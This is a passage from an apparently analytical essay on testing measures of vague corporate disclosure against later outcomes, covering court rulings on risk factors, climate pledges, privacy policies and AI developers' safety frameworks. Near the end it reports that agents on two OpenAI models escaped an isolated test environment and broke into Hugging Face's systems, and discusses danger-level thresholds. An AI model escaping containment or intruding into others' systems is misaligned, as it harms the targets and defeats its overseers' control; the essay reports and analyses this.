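As with data breaches, some misreporting never comes to light, but all of these studies treat a firm with no recorded misconduct as honest. A label captures only

observed rate = true rate × chance of discovery

and the text may be related to either part. Suppose that 10% of firms misreport, whether their reports are clear or opaque. Clear reports make it easier for analysts and journalists to notice that something doesn't add up, so people discover 30% of the misreporting at clear reporters and 15% at opaque ones:

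| | Clear reporters | Opaque reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms that misreport | 100 | 100 |
| Discovered | 30 | 15 |
| Undiscovered | 70 | 85 |
| Observed rate | 3% | 1.5% |

If misreporting is detected half as often at opaque firms as at other firms, opaque firms look half as risky even when they misreport just as often. If they misreported twice as often, the observed rates would be equal and a researcher would conclude that opacity doesn't matter. A bigger sample would make the estimates more precise without removing the bias. The problem is most extreme for promises so vague that nobody can show that a firm has broken them.

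Lennox and Pittman concluded that firms audited by the Big 4, the largest accounting networks, commit less fraud. Yust and his colleagues later found that the SEC may be less likely to investigate these firms, which could explain the earlier result. To address this, they combine SEC cases that allege fraud with shareholder suits that courts have not dismissed, since private lawyers may pursue cases that the SEC passes over. This helps only to the extent that lawyers and the SEC miss different frauds.

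Enforcement data can also overstate how well a measure detects misreporting. Brown and colleagues note that the SEC has developed software to detect anomalies in the text of firms' disclosures. If the software directs investigators to firms with unusual wording, a similar measure will predict enforcement releases even if those firms misreport no more than others.

Misreporting also takes time to discover. On the broadest definition used by Larcker and Zakolyukina, 20% of finance chiefs' calls in 2003 were deceptive, compared with 4% in 2007. Part of the fall must come from the shorter time available to discover problems with the later calls. Anyone comparing disclosure before and after a recent reform could mistake this delay for an improvement in honesty.

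Researchers rarely know how likely misreporting is to be discovered, but they can show how much their result depends on it. The observed ratio of misreporting between two groups is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their chances of discovery. Suppose vague reporters have 1.2 times as much recorded misreporting as specific ones. If discovery is equally likely in both groups, the true ratio is also 1.2, but if it is half as likely among vague reporters, the true ratio is 2.4.

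A better test would compare firms that came under similar scrutiny regardless of what they wrote. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. Comparing clients that wrote specific disclosures with those that wrote vague ones wouldn't reveal every case of misreporting, but the chances of discovering it should differ less than usual between the two groups.

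## Rulings by courts and comments by the securities regulator

A judge in a shareholder suit may rule on whether a firm's warnings were good enough to protect it from liability, and the SEC's staff may tell a firm that its risk factors are too vague. These judgments look like the most direct test available for a measure of disclosure quality, because they concern the text itself, whereas restatements concern a firm's figures.

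### The safe harbour for forecasts

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for "forward-looking statements", such as revenue projections or plans for new products, because it worried that the threat of lawsuits was discouraging managers from publishing forecasts. Under *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, shareholders who sue cannot hold a firm liable for such a statement if the firm labels it as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results differ. The firm is also protected if the statement is immaterial, or if the shareholders can't prove that the person who made or approved it knew it was false.

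Only one of these conditions has to be met, so on the wording of the statute an adequate warning can protect a forecast that an executive knew to be false. Judges usually decide whether the forecast is protected when the firm asks them to dismiss the suit, before shareholders have seen the firm's internal documents. An executive who gives a forecast aloud can rely on warnings in a written document, often Item 1A of the 10-K.

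Congress did not define "meaningful", but the report accompanying the law said that boilerplate would not qualify. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the risk factors the SEC requires may count as meaningful cautionary language. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), legal teams still advise firms to compile exhaustive lists of generic hazards to win the law's protection.

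### Comment letters

SEC staff review every listed firm's filings at least once every three years. If they find a problem, they send a comment letter asking the firm to explain or revise its disclosure. They don't publish a verdict when they find no problem, so a researcher can't distinguish a filing that satisfied the staff from one that nobody at the SEC read that year.

The staff may miss problems even in a text they read. Mayew (2020) reports that they were more likely to overlook an accounting error when they asked about state sponsors of terrorism in their letter. The number of letters also depends on the SEC's priorities. *SEC Comment Letter Trends* (Forvis Mazars, 2024) describes a substantial increase in comments on risk factors in 2022 and 2023. *Fewer Comment Letters, Sharper Focus* (Juarez) reports that the total number of letters fell in the year to June 2025. Neither change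 is evidence that firms' reports got worse or better.

### The reasons judges and staff give

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, examined which risk factor disclosures judges and the SEC assess favorably. The published abstract gives the direction of the results but not their size, so the figures below come from the 2018 manuscript.

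The researchers first collected the reasons that judges gave in 409 opinions from lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2015. Judges found the firm's warnings adequate in 264 of them and inadequate in 145. These were the main reasons:

| Warnings adequate | Times cited | Warnings inadequate | Times cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the legal requirement to warn | 94 | Left out a material risk | 51 |
| Specific or tailored to the firm | 57 | Left out important facts | 46 |
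| Included the risk that came true | 56 | No warning with the statement | 35 |
| No clear explanation | 47 | Vague or boilerplate | 35 |
| Long or extensive | 30 | The "risk" was already happening | 20 |

When judges mention specificity, they treat it as a virtue, as lawmakers intended. But they mention it in a minority of cases, and many of the unfavourable rulings have little to do with style. If a firm warns that it might lose a customer who has already left, its fault is concealing what it knew, which a program that counts names and dates can't detect.

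The SEC's staff ask firms to add detail more often than to remove it. In a random sample of 200 letters, they asked firms 84 times to be more specific and 83 times to explain or clarify a risk. They asked for an additional risk factor 57 times and for the removal of one only 7 times. This is surprising because the agency complains about the length of disclosures.

### Which texts get the unfavourable verdicts

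Cazier and colleagues then tested whether their measures of the text predicted the court rulings and SEC comments. The court sample covers 144 lawsuits filed from 2006 onward, spanning 231 firm-years. The SEC sample covers 33,725 firm-years, of which 1,607 (4.8%) received a letter about risk factors. The manuscript's tables give slightly different totals, including 246 firm-years for the lawsuits.

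Vagueness is Hope and colleagues' specificity measure with the sign reversed, so a higher score means vaguer text. Length is the number of words in Item 1A. The researchers compared each firm's vagueness and length with those of the firm whose business description was most similar. Standardization is the share of words in sentences that rely on three-word phrases common in the firm's industry. The correlation between vagueness and standardization was only 0.22, so the two meanings of "boilerplate" apply to largely different texts.

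The next table converts the manuscript's coefficients into changes in the odds of an unfavourable verdict. Each row compares a text at the 75th percentile of the measure with one at the 25th, using the models that include one measure at a time. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Text | Judge rules it inadequate | SEC comments on it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | −52% (−75 to −5) | +4% (−3 to +10) |
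| Less specific | −44% (−66 to −6) | −5% (−10 to +1) |
| More standardized | −35% (−68 to +32) | −15% (−21 to −9) |

Longer text and less specific text both did better in front of judges, contrary to the formal guidance. In the court sample, the longer text is about 2.4 times as long as the shorter one, and the less specific text has about 12 fewer names and figures per 1,000 words. The SEC's staff seem to have cared mainly about standardization, and they too favoured the kind of text their guidance discourages.

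The manuscript reports larger effects for vagueness, which deserve less trust. In a model with all three measures and controls for the topics that the risk factors discuss, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vagueness lowers the probability of an unfavourable ruling by 13.7 percentage points, and the same change in length lowers it by 7.6 points. But this model has roughly 60 coefficients for 246 observations, and its coefficient on vagueness is more than three times the one in the simpler model. Cazier and colleagues left the topic controls out of their main model because they feared overfitting, but both figures come from the model that includes them.

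Even the simpler result is fragile. A ruling counts once for every annual report filed in the period the suit covers, so the 246 observations come from only 144 lawsuits. The manuscript mentions no adjustment for this repetition. Adjusting for it could raise the standard errors by about 30%, and the result for specificity would then no longer be statistically significant.

The SEC result is much more precise, but the effect is small. In the full model, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of standardization lowers the chance of a letter by about half a percentage point. The result was similar among firms that had received a letter on any subject that year, whose filings the staff had certainly read.

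The SEC staff apparently preferred phrases common in the firm's own industry. When Cazier and colleagues instead counted phrases common across all firms, they found no relation with comment letters. The SEC's standard complaint is about risks that could apply to any company, but texts full of such language don't seem to have drawn more or fewer letters.

### Why general and familiar wording does well

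Cazier and colleagues explain the result on specificity by arguing that general wording covers more of what might go wrong. Suppose that ten kinds of mishap can hit firms in an industry, and that two of them account for 60% of the danger to a particular firm. If the firm describes only those two, there is a 60% chance that it will have warned of the mishap that leads to a lawsuit. If it lists all ten in general terms, it is certain to have done so. An investor would learn more from the shorter text, but a judge who asks whether the firm mentioned what happened will prefer the list, because the legal test doesn't penalise the firm for warning of nine mishaps that didn't occur.

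In the manuscript, the result for specificity came mainly from the names of people, places and organisations, and less from amounts and dates, which supports this account. Naming one supplier leaves the others out of the warning, while adding a dollar figure usually does not narrow it in the same way.

Judges may use the length of a firm's risk disclosure as a shortcut, because they can see that it lists many risks but can't easily check whether it lists the most important ones. In dismissing a suit against Motorola, one judge noted that the company's risk factors ran beyond eight pages.

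The likely explanation for standardized text is that other firms set the norm. Courts follow precedent, and one accepted a warning from the technology firm Fusion-io because it was "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit", a federal appeals court. The SEC assigns its reviewers by industry, so they may see no reason to question text that resembles what other firms in the industry write. Cazier and colleagues report in their published article that once a judge has accepted a firm's wording, its industry peers borrow that wording more often, and that rulings lead peers to lengthen their own risk factors.

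But firms also copy each other when no court has approved anything. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors* quotes a study by Choi and colleagues of about 3,000 firms' Covid-19 warnings, which found "follow the leader" copying of the first disclosures. So copying alone doesn't show that firms are seeking legal protection. Cazier and colleagues also acknowledge that the longer and more general texts may be better in ways they didn't measure.

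### Only sued firms get a ruling

Selection is an alternative explanation for the court result. If specific warnings discourage lawyers from bringing weak cases, firms that gave such warnings and still end up in court will face stronger cases on average, and so lose more often.

An invented example shows that this could reverse the result. Take 100 possible suits against firms with specific texts and 100 against firms with vague ones, half of them strong and half weak. Suppose that in every kind of case the specific text lowers the chance of an unfavourable ruling by 10 percentage points, but that it also deters 40 of the 50 weak suits:

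| | Specific texts | Vague texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong suits that reach a ruling | 50 | 50 |
| Ruled inadequate | 25 (50%) | 30 (60%) |
| Weak suits that reach a ruling | 10 | 50 |
| Ruled inadequate | 1 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| All rulings | 60 | 100 |
| Ruled inadequate | 26 (43%) | 40 (40%) |

Firms that used specific text did better in both kinds of case and faced fewer suits, but a researcher who looked only at rulings would conclude that specific text is slightly worse.

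The manuscript's descriptive statistics allow a crude check. If specific text deterred suits on this scale, firms with rulings would use roughly 2 fewer names and figures per 1,000 words than firms in general. But the court sample and the much broader SEC sample differ in average specificity by less than 0.1 per 1,000 words, with a margin of error of just under 2. Specificity is again measured against each firm's closest peer. Deterrence as strong as in the example looks unlikely, but the check can't rule out a weaker effect. It also can't rule out selection at later stages. Firms settle some suits before any ruling, and Cazier and colleagues had to drop 62 cases in which the judge never said whether the warnings were adequate.

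Selection is a smaller problem for comment letters, because the regulator's staff review every firm sooner or later. In that setting, firms with vague text had about 5% better odds, and the true difference may be zero. The claim that vagueness helps firms therefore rests mostly on 144 lawsuits. The claim that resembling others in the industry helps them has stronger support.

### Firms that revise after a peer's letter

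*The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) complicates the second claim. It covers firms that received no letter themselves. These firms changed their risk factor disclosures more in the following year if the SEC had commented on the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the leader, they also wrote more text specific to their own firm, which made them less likely to receive a comment on their risk factors.

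Brown, Tian and Tucker measure firm-specific text by removing the language that a firm shares with its industry and with the market. Firm-specific text is close to the opposite of standardized text, yet more of it was associated with fewer comment letters. The two findings may be compatible because one concerns differences between firms and the other concerns revisions after a warning. A firm that has just seen the leader's letter knows what the staff are looking for. It can add its own details to that passage and keep its industry's usual language everywhere else. This is a guess, and a study that measured both kinds of change in the same firms would be more convincing.

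The spillover also makes comment letters harder to use as an outcome, because a letter to one firm changes the texts of others, and firms without letters are therefore not an unaffected comparison group. Letters and rulings may have opposite effects on disclosure, since peers wrote more about themselves after a letter to the industry leader and borrowed more from each other after a favourable ruling.

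### Opposite marks for specific text

Share prices moved more when risk factors were specific in Hope and colleagues' study, but judges were more likely to find such risk factors inadequate in Cazier and colleagues' study. The two results therefore seem to conflict on whether a higher specificity score indicates better disclosure.

Both results can be true because investors and judges use the text at different times. Investors read it before anyone knows what will go wrong, and benefit from learning which risks matter most at this firm. A judge has to decide, after something has gone wrong, whether the firm gave fair warning of that one event. A text that focuses on the most important risks therefore helps investors but may expose the firm to liability.

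The two results also come from different parts of the score. Investors' reactions were related to amounts and dates but not significantly to names, while the rulings were related mainly to names. A firm that put more figures in its risk factors and named fewer suppliers might do well with both investors and courts, yet its specificity score could stay the same. This is a good reason to report the components separately.

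Investors can also misjudge disclosures. Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that investors and analysts reacted too little when firms updated their risk factors in quarterly reports. The delay came mainly from important updates that did not specify how the risk would affect the business. Vague wording can therefore make investors slow to recognise bad news, even if the wording would satisfy a court.

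### Approval as ground truth

Given these results, a program trained on rulings, with "adequate" as the label for good disclosure, would give high scores to long texts with few names. A firm could then raise its score by deleting the name of its main supplier. If the program predicted rulings very well, that would show it had learned what protects firms in court, which is useful to their lawyers but is little evidence of what investors learn. An ambiguous AI safety framework could protect its developer in much the same way, because critics would struggle to prove a breach.

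The reasons that judges and SEC staff give are more useful than their verdicts. A researcher could take the passages SEC staff called too general and compare their specificity scores with those of other passages in the same report. This would hold the firm, year and reviewer fixed and test whether the score agrees with an expert's view of what is vague. The 57 rulings that praised specific warnings and the 35 that criticised vague ones could serve the same purpose, though they are few. Either test would support only construct validity.

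Labels based on rulings may also go out of date. The rulings Cazier and colleagues use date from 2006 to 2015. Eichenberger and Zelichov write in *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* that courts have recently examined risk factors more closely, and they object to courts treating these disclosures as a source of liability in their own right.

The SEC may change the incentives too. In February 2026 Atkins suggested a safe harbour for firms that leave out the effects of publicised events likely to affect most companies. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reports his argument that firms could then concentrate on risks "more distinctive to their business". Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce supports such a rule. Norges Bank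 Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that even when a risk is common, investors need to know how a particular company is exposed to it.

If the SEC adopts the idea, the change will test the legal explanation better than the rulings do. If that explanation is right, generic warnings should then shrink most at the firms facing the greatest threat of lawsuits. If they shrink equally everywhere, or not at all, habit and copying are more likely reasons that firms write them.

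## Written promises compared with later conduct

Researchers can check whether a firm keeps a promise because, unlike a warning about what might happen to the firm, a promise states what the firm says it will do. Many firms now publish promises about greenhouse gases and their customers' data. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, followed 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emission industries. The number that had pledged to reach net zero emissions by around mid-century rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 by 2024.

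### The cheap talk index

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and doesn't bind the sender. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, tried to measure how much of what a firm says about climate is cheap talk. They used ClimateBERT, a language model they had trained further on about two million paragraphs from climate news, research abstracts and company reports.

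The model first finds the paragraphs in an annual report that deal with climate. It then labels each one twice, first as a commitment or not, and then as specific or not. "We are committed to a greener future" would be a commitment without specifics, while "we will cut emissions from our plants by 30% between 2018 and 2025" would be a specific one. The cheap talk index is

index = commitment paragraphs that are not specific / all commitment paragraphs

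A firm with ten commitment paragraphs, six of them unspecific, scores 0.6. If it adds ten specific paragraphs and leaves the others unchanged, its score halves to 0.3. A firm that makes no commitments has no score, because the formula would divide by zero. A firm that deletes all its climate promises therefore drops out of the data instead of getting a bad score.

The index also covers only annual reports. In an article for the investor network PRI, the researchers explain that they chose these partly because readers expect to find financially relevant disclosures there. But a firm that keeps its detailed targets in a separate sustainability report may look vague.

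### Does the index come before the emissions?

The sample contains 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from the roughly 1,500 firms in the MSCI World share index. The coefficients below come from Bingler and colleagues' slides on the study, so the published ones may differ. The researchers regressed the growth in a firm's emissions on its index, comparing firms in the same sector and year and allowing for differences between countries. The emissions model has no controls for a firm's size, finances or past emissions. For 2017 to 2020 the slides give two versions of each estimate:

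| Period | Emissions | Coefficient on the index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | Own operations and purchased energy | −0.098 | 0.38 |
| 2010–2020 | Total | −0.017 | 0.86 |
| 2017–2020 | Own operations and purchased energy | 0.073 and 0.135 | 0.28 and 0.01 |
| 2017–2020 | Total | 0.320 and 0.323 | below 0.001 |

If the outcome is proportional growth, the last row means that total emissions grew about 3 percentage points faster at firms whose index was 0.1 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 5 points. That would be a large effect. This result is the basis for the slides' conclusion that "cheap talkers increase emissions more".

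Over the full eleven years, however, there was no relation. The estimate for the whole period is roughly an average of the estimates for its parts, so the relation from 2010 to 2016 was probably negative. If the index varied about as much in both periods, the earlier coefficient for total emissions would be around −0.26, meaning emissions grew more slowly at firms with vaguer promises. Using the index in 2016 to find firms with rising emissions would therefore probably have worked worse than chance. Promises may have become a better guide to later emissions after 2017, when an international task force, the TCFD, published its recommendations for climate disclosure.

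The strongest result is for total emissions, but the data for these are the least reliable. They include emissions from a firm's suppliers and customers, which data providers often have to estimate.

A bigger problem is that the researchers matched each year's emissions growth with the index from the report on that same year. A firm writes its 2018 report in early 2019, so its managers may write vaguely because they already know that emissions went up. Even the positive result therefore shows only that the index moves with emissions or follows them. To test predictive validity, the researchers would need to use the index to predict the next year's growth and control for growth in the current year.

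They did use the previous year's cheap talk index to predict negative news coverage, which they measured by the severity, novelty and reach of news about a firm's environmental incidents. The controls included the firm's finances, its emissions and the share of its report that deals with climate. The cheap talk index had a coefficient of 0.0058 for 2010 to 2020 (p = 0.08) and 0.0110 for 2017 to 2020 (p = 0.01). Given the sample sizes, these correspond to correlations of only about 0.02 and 0.04 after the controls.

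The index is measured before the outcome, but earlier bad news may explain both. Firms with more negative coverage had a higher index in the same year, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that firms make vague promises to repair their reputations. Their model of later news does not control for earlier news, so a long pollution scandal could make the index look predictive, just as repeated data breaches can for text about cybersecurity.

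### Large emitters write specifically

Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, tested whether the largest polluters write the vaguest promises. They applied the same ClimateBERT classifiers to one recent report from each of 828 US-listed firms. They called a report specific if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs were specific, and 78% of the reports met that standard.

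The share of reports that were specific rose with direct emissions, from 66% among the firms with the lowest emissions to 100% among those with the highest. Large emitters were also more likely to make explicit commitments. Bingler and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Their index was about 0.04 to 0.06 lower at firms on the target list of Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses the largest emitters to act.

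The result from Hassani and colleagues doesn't contradict a positive relation between vagueness and emissions growth. They used each firm's level of emissions, which mostly reflects its size and industry. A cement maker emits more than a bank however well it keeps its promises, and its shareholders ask it harder questions. Each firm also appears only once, so the comparison can't show whether the vagueness or the emissions came first.

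The paper is inconsistent in two places. Hassani and colleagues say their results support their first hypothesis, that high emitters write generic commitments or none, but the results show the reverse. A later discussion also gives the share of firms with commitments as 70%, while the results tables give 86.5%. The percentages above come from the main results. The researchers also tried to estimate emissions from the text features and concluded that this was not feasible without other data, because firms' reports were too alike. That negative finding is probably the most useful one for anyone hoping to use such scores in place of emissions data.

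### Targets that fell due in 2020

Emissions growth is a rough test of a promise, because a firm may have promised only to slow that growth. A target with a deadline allows a better test. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (*Nature Climate Change*, January 2025), Lu, Kim and Jiang looked up what had happened to the targets of 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. The firms had reported these targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data.

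| What the firm reported | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target met | 633 | 61% |
| Target missed | 88 | 8% |
| Nothing, or a later deadline | 320 | 31% |

For every firm that admitted missing its target, more than three dropped theirs without giving an outcome. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes Finnair's case. In 2017 the airline said it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. It didn't mention this target in its financial statements for 2020, but included two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

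The failures drew little attention. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that had missed their targets. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 firms issued a press release about missing its target, but the researchers found 12 press releases about targets that firms had met. News media covered three of the failures, all at firms that had admitted them in their own reports, and none of the dropped targets.

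The researchers also found no significant reaction to the failures in share prices or trading volume, and no significant harm to the firms' environmental ratings. Hardly anyone had heard of the failures, so the lack of a market reaction doesn't show that investors are indifferent to broken climate promises. Rating agencies did respond well when firms announced new targets. NewClimate Institute, a research group, likewise complains that the current system rewards ambition over action.

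Meeting a target is weaker evidence of good conduct than it sounds. The deadline fell in the first year of the pandemic, when an airline could cut its emissions just by flying less. Firms also choose their own targets, and a cautious firm can promise a cut it has almost made already. According to Dietz and Hastreiter's review of earlier work, firms were more likely to meet their targets, or to reduce emissions after setting them, when the targets were demanding or covered absolute emissions. This gives some support to the idea that the content of a promise is informative, although firms confident of success may simply be more willing to set such targets.

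### A dropped target is a missing outcome

Of the 721 firms that reported an outcome, 12% had missed their target. Firms probably didn't drop targets at random, so 12% is unlikely to be a fair estimate for all 1,041. Columbia News Service reports that Lu and colleagues checked 117 of the dropped targets against the firms' emissions and found that 63% of those firms would have missed them, which Lu called "the issue with selective disclosure."

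If the same share applied to all 320 firms, the true failure rate would be about 28%, more than twice the rate among firms that reported. But the 117 are not a random sample, because they are the firms that had promised to cut their absolute emissions, a target anyone can check with two years of emissions figures. Finnair's target was for emissions relative to output, so checking it would also take output figures, measured the way the airline intended. Without any assumption about the missing firms, the share of the 1,041 firms that missed their targets could be anywhere from 8% to 39%.

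Targets that firms quietly drop could easily spoil a test of vagueness, because vague targets are easier to drop. For example, firms might set 100 specific and 100 vague targets, and miss 40 of the specific ones and 50 of the vague ones. If they quietly drop 10 of the missed specific targets and 40 of the missed vague ones, the reported outcomes will show misses for 30 of 90 specific targets (33%) and 10 of 60 vague ones (17%). A researcher who leaves out the dropped targets would find that firms miss vague targets about half as often as specific ones, when they actually miss them more often.

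A researcher can avoid this mistake by calculating each failure rate twice, once counting every dropped target as met and once counting every dropped target as missed. In the example, the failure rate is between 30% and 40% for specific targets and between 10% and 50% for vague ones. Because these ranges overlap, the reported outcomes don't show which kind of promise firms keep more often.

The researcher can also treat dropping a target as an outcome. A firm that announces a target and never reports the result has failed to account for a promise, whatever happened to its emissions. In the example, firms dropped 10% of the specific targets and 40% of the vague ones, a difference that can be measured without guessing the missing results.

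Lu and colleagues' data would be well suited to this, but their agreement with CDP forbids them to name the firms whose targets disappeared, so other researchers can't match the list to a text score. CDP has also removed a search function that gave the public access to a small number of firms' responses.

### Firms that pledged and similar firms that did not

A firm that keeps a promise might have done the same thing without making it. Dietz and Hastreiter address this with a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at firms that made no pledge from the change at firms that did. If emissions fall by 5% after a pledge and by 3% over the same years at comparable firms without one, the estimated effect of the pledge is a cut of about 2%.

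The comparison requires firms that were similar before any of them pledged. In the raw data, firms that later adopted net zero targets already scored 1.84 on a measure of climate management, compared with 1.21 for the others. Dietz and Hastreiter therefore matched firms on this score and on size, emissions, region and sector, which removed nearly all of the difference.

In the years after a pledge, the matched firms generally had lower emissions than expected from the comparison firms, but the confidence intervals always included zero. The researchers conclude that the pledges were more than symbolic but did not transform firms immediately. Some demanding management practices improved, often starting shortly before the pledge, so the pledge may have announced a change already under way. The comparison firms were also improving, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. The Grantham Research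 Institute, which published the study, attributes the weak average effects to this narrowing.

Noise in the emissions data makes a small effect almost impossible to detect. The change in the logarithm of a firm's emissions between 2019 and 2023 had a standard deviation of 0.575. With that much variation, a simple comparison of 645 pledging firms with 645 others, the number of matches in the study, has a margin of error of about 6%, so a real cut of 5% could easily go undetected. At one firm, recorded emissions rose about 250-fold, which must come from a merger, a change of method or an error. *An audit of corporate decarbonisation ambition against low carbon futures* warns about such spurious changes, which also occur when a firm sells a high-emitting business.

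The size of the fall also depends on the unit of measurement. Over those four years, average absolute emissions in Dietz and Hastreiter's sample fell by about 7%, but average emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about 25%. A firm that doubles its prices and sells the same amount halves its emissions per dollar without emitting any less. For around 200 firms, the researchers had a better measure, emissions per tonne of steel or unit of energy sold. It suggested a larger fall after a pledge, but the sample was too small for matching.

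Dietz and Hastreiter compare firms with and without a pledge but do not score the wording. A researcher could use their design to test the cheap talk index by letting the effect of a pledge differ between firms with specific and vague commitments, and checking whether emissions fall more after the specific ones. This would split the pledging firms into smaller groups and make the estimates even less precise. Since most of the pledges fall due in 2050, a firm that has done little so far may be breaking its promise or waiting for cheaper technology.

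### Privacy policies and the data that apps send

Privacy policies describe what firms do now, and outsiders can check part of that description without asking the firm. A researcher can run an app on a phone and record what it transmits. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020) built PoliCheck, a program that compares such records with the apps' written policies on a large scale.

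The program treats each transmission as a pair, a type of data and a recipient, such as the phone's location and an advertising network. It then looks for statements in the policy that cover the pair. A disclosure is clear if the policy names both, and vague if it covers them only in broad terms. For example, an app that sends an email address to an advertiser might say only that it may share "personal information" with "partners". The program counts a transmission as consistent with the policy if the disclosure is clear or vague, and as inconsistent if the policy omits the transmission, denies it, or contradicts itself about it.

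Across 13,796 apps, Andow and colleagues found that up to 42.4% either failed to disclose a sensitive transmission or disclosed it incorrectly. A check that ignored who received the data, as earlier programs had, would have wrongly passed up to 38.4% of the apps. For example, it would pass an app that sends location data to someone else even though its policy mentions only the developer receiving that data.

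These counts predate Apple's and Google's requirement that developers fill in standard privacy labels. Later work suggests that the problem extended beyond phones. Trimananda, Le and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of comparison in *OVRseen* for apps on Oculus virtual-reality headsets and found that policies did not properly disclose about 70% of the data flows.

PoliCheck is valuable for judging a vagueness score because it has a separate category for vague disclosures. Suppose an app sends location data to an advertiser and its policy omits this. If the developer adds a sentence about sharing "information" with "third parties", the app moves from inconsistent to vague, although it still sends the same data. Counting only contradictions would make the developer seem more honest than before. The more a policy permits, the fewer promises it contains for the app to break, so a low rate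 of violations can reflect either good conduct or loose drafting. Researchers need to report the share of vague disclosures alongside the share of violations, as PoliCheck allows.

Recorded data transmissions from apps are the strongest kind of outcome in the literature on disclosure measures. Unlike share-price reactions, restatements or court rulings, they don't depend on someone else noticing a problem first. A researcher can test every app in the same way, including apps nobody has complained about, so a badly written policy doesn't protect its developer from scrutiny. The transmissions are also the conduct that the policy describes.

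Even so, the usual version of the test doesn't measure predictive validity, because researchers record the traffic at about the same time as they collect the policy. They could easily fix this by running the apps again a year later. The test also shows only what the app sends while someone is using it, which is harder to fix. Once the data reach the developer's servers, outsiders can't see whether the developer sells them, so the test can't check promises such as "we never sell your data."

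Most corporate promises concern conduct that researchers cannot observe directly. When a firm promises to spend a safety budget, train its staff or consult its board, what researchers know about its conduct usually comes from the firm. The same is true of most emissions figures and of AI developers' voluntary commitments, which outsiders judge largely from what the developers publish. When the firm supplies both the promise and the evidence, researchers can find that the two agree without learning much about what the firm did. Independent measurements, such as satellite readings of methane from an oil field, would help test some climate promises, but only if the promise is precise enough to compare with the reading.

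## Later events that could test AI safety frameworks

AI safety frameworks are mostly promises about conduct that outsiders cannot see, but much of that conduct became public in 2026. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI announced that models had reached dangerous levels, paused training, argued with critics over alleged breaches and rewrote their rules. OpenAI's models also broke into another company's systems, and California sued.

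Any of these events could be used as an outcome to test a vagueness score. How useful each one is depends on who observes it and who decides what it means, and vague wording can affect both.

### Who decides how dangerous a model is

A threshold determination is a developer's statement of whether a model has reached a danger level named in the developer's framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

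*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, describes the High level as "pretty vague" and the Critical level as extremely high.

OpenAI's staff test each new model and report to a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders. The group uses "holistic judgment", in the framework's words, to weigh the test results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside evaluators may contribute evidence when OpenAI thinks a case needs them, but they have no vote.

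Deciding whether to classify a model as High can take a lot of judgement, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. In the safety report published with the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it treats the model as High but has no definitive evidence that it is. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on three sets of tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for High.

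OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it did not carry out operations consistently enough. On OpenAI's test of consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. The gap was wider in simulated network attacks, where the new model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one in 8. But the new model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular. Another developer could have rated the new model below High on the same results.

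A precautionary rating reflects the developer's caution as well as the model's ability, so researchers should record "we cannot rule out that the model has reached this level" separately from "the model has reached this level".

### The dispute over "Critical"

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reports that several outsiders argued that this met OpenAI's definition of the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level and said it was reviewing the incident.

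Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical. But he saw room for dispute in the phrase "of all severity levels", because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents exploited were of the most severe kind.

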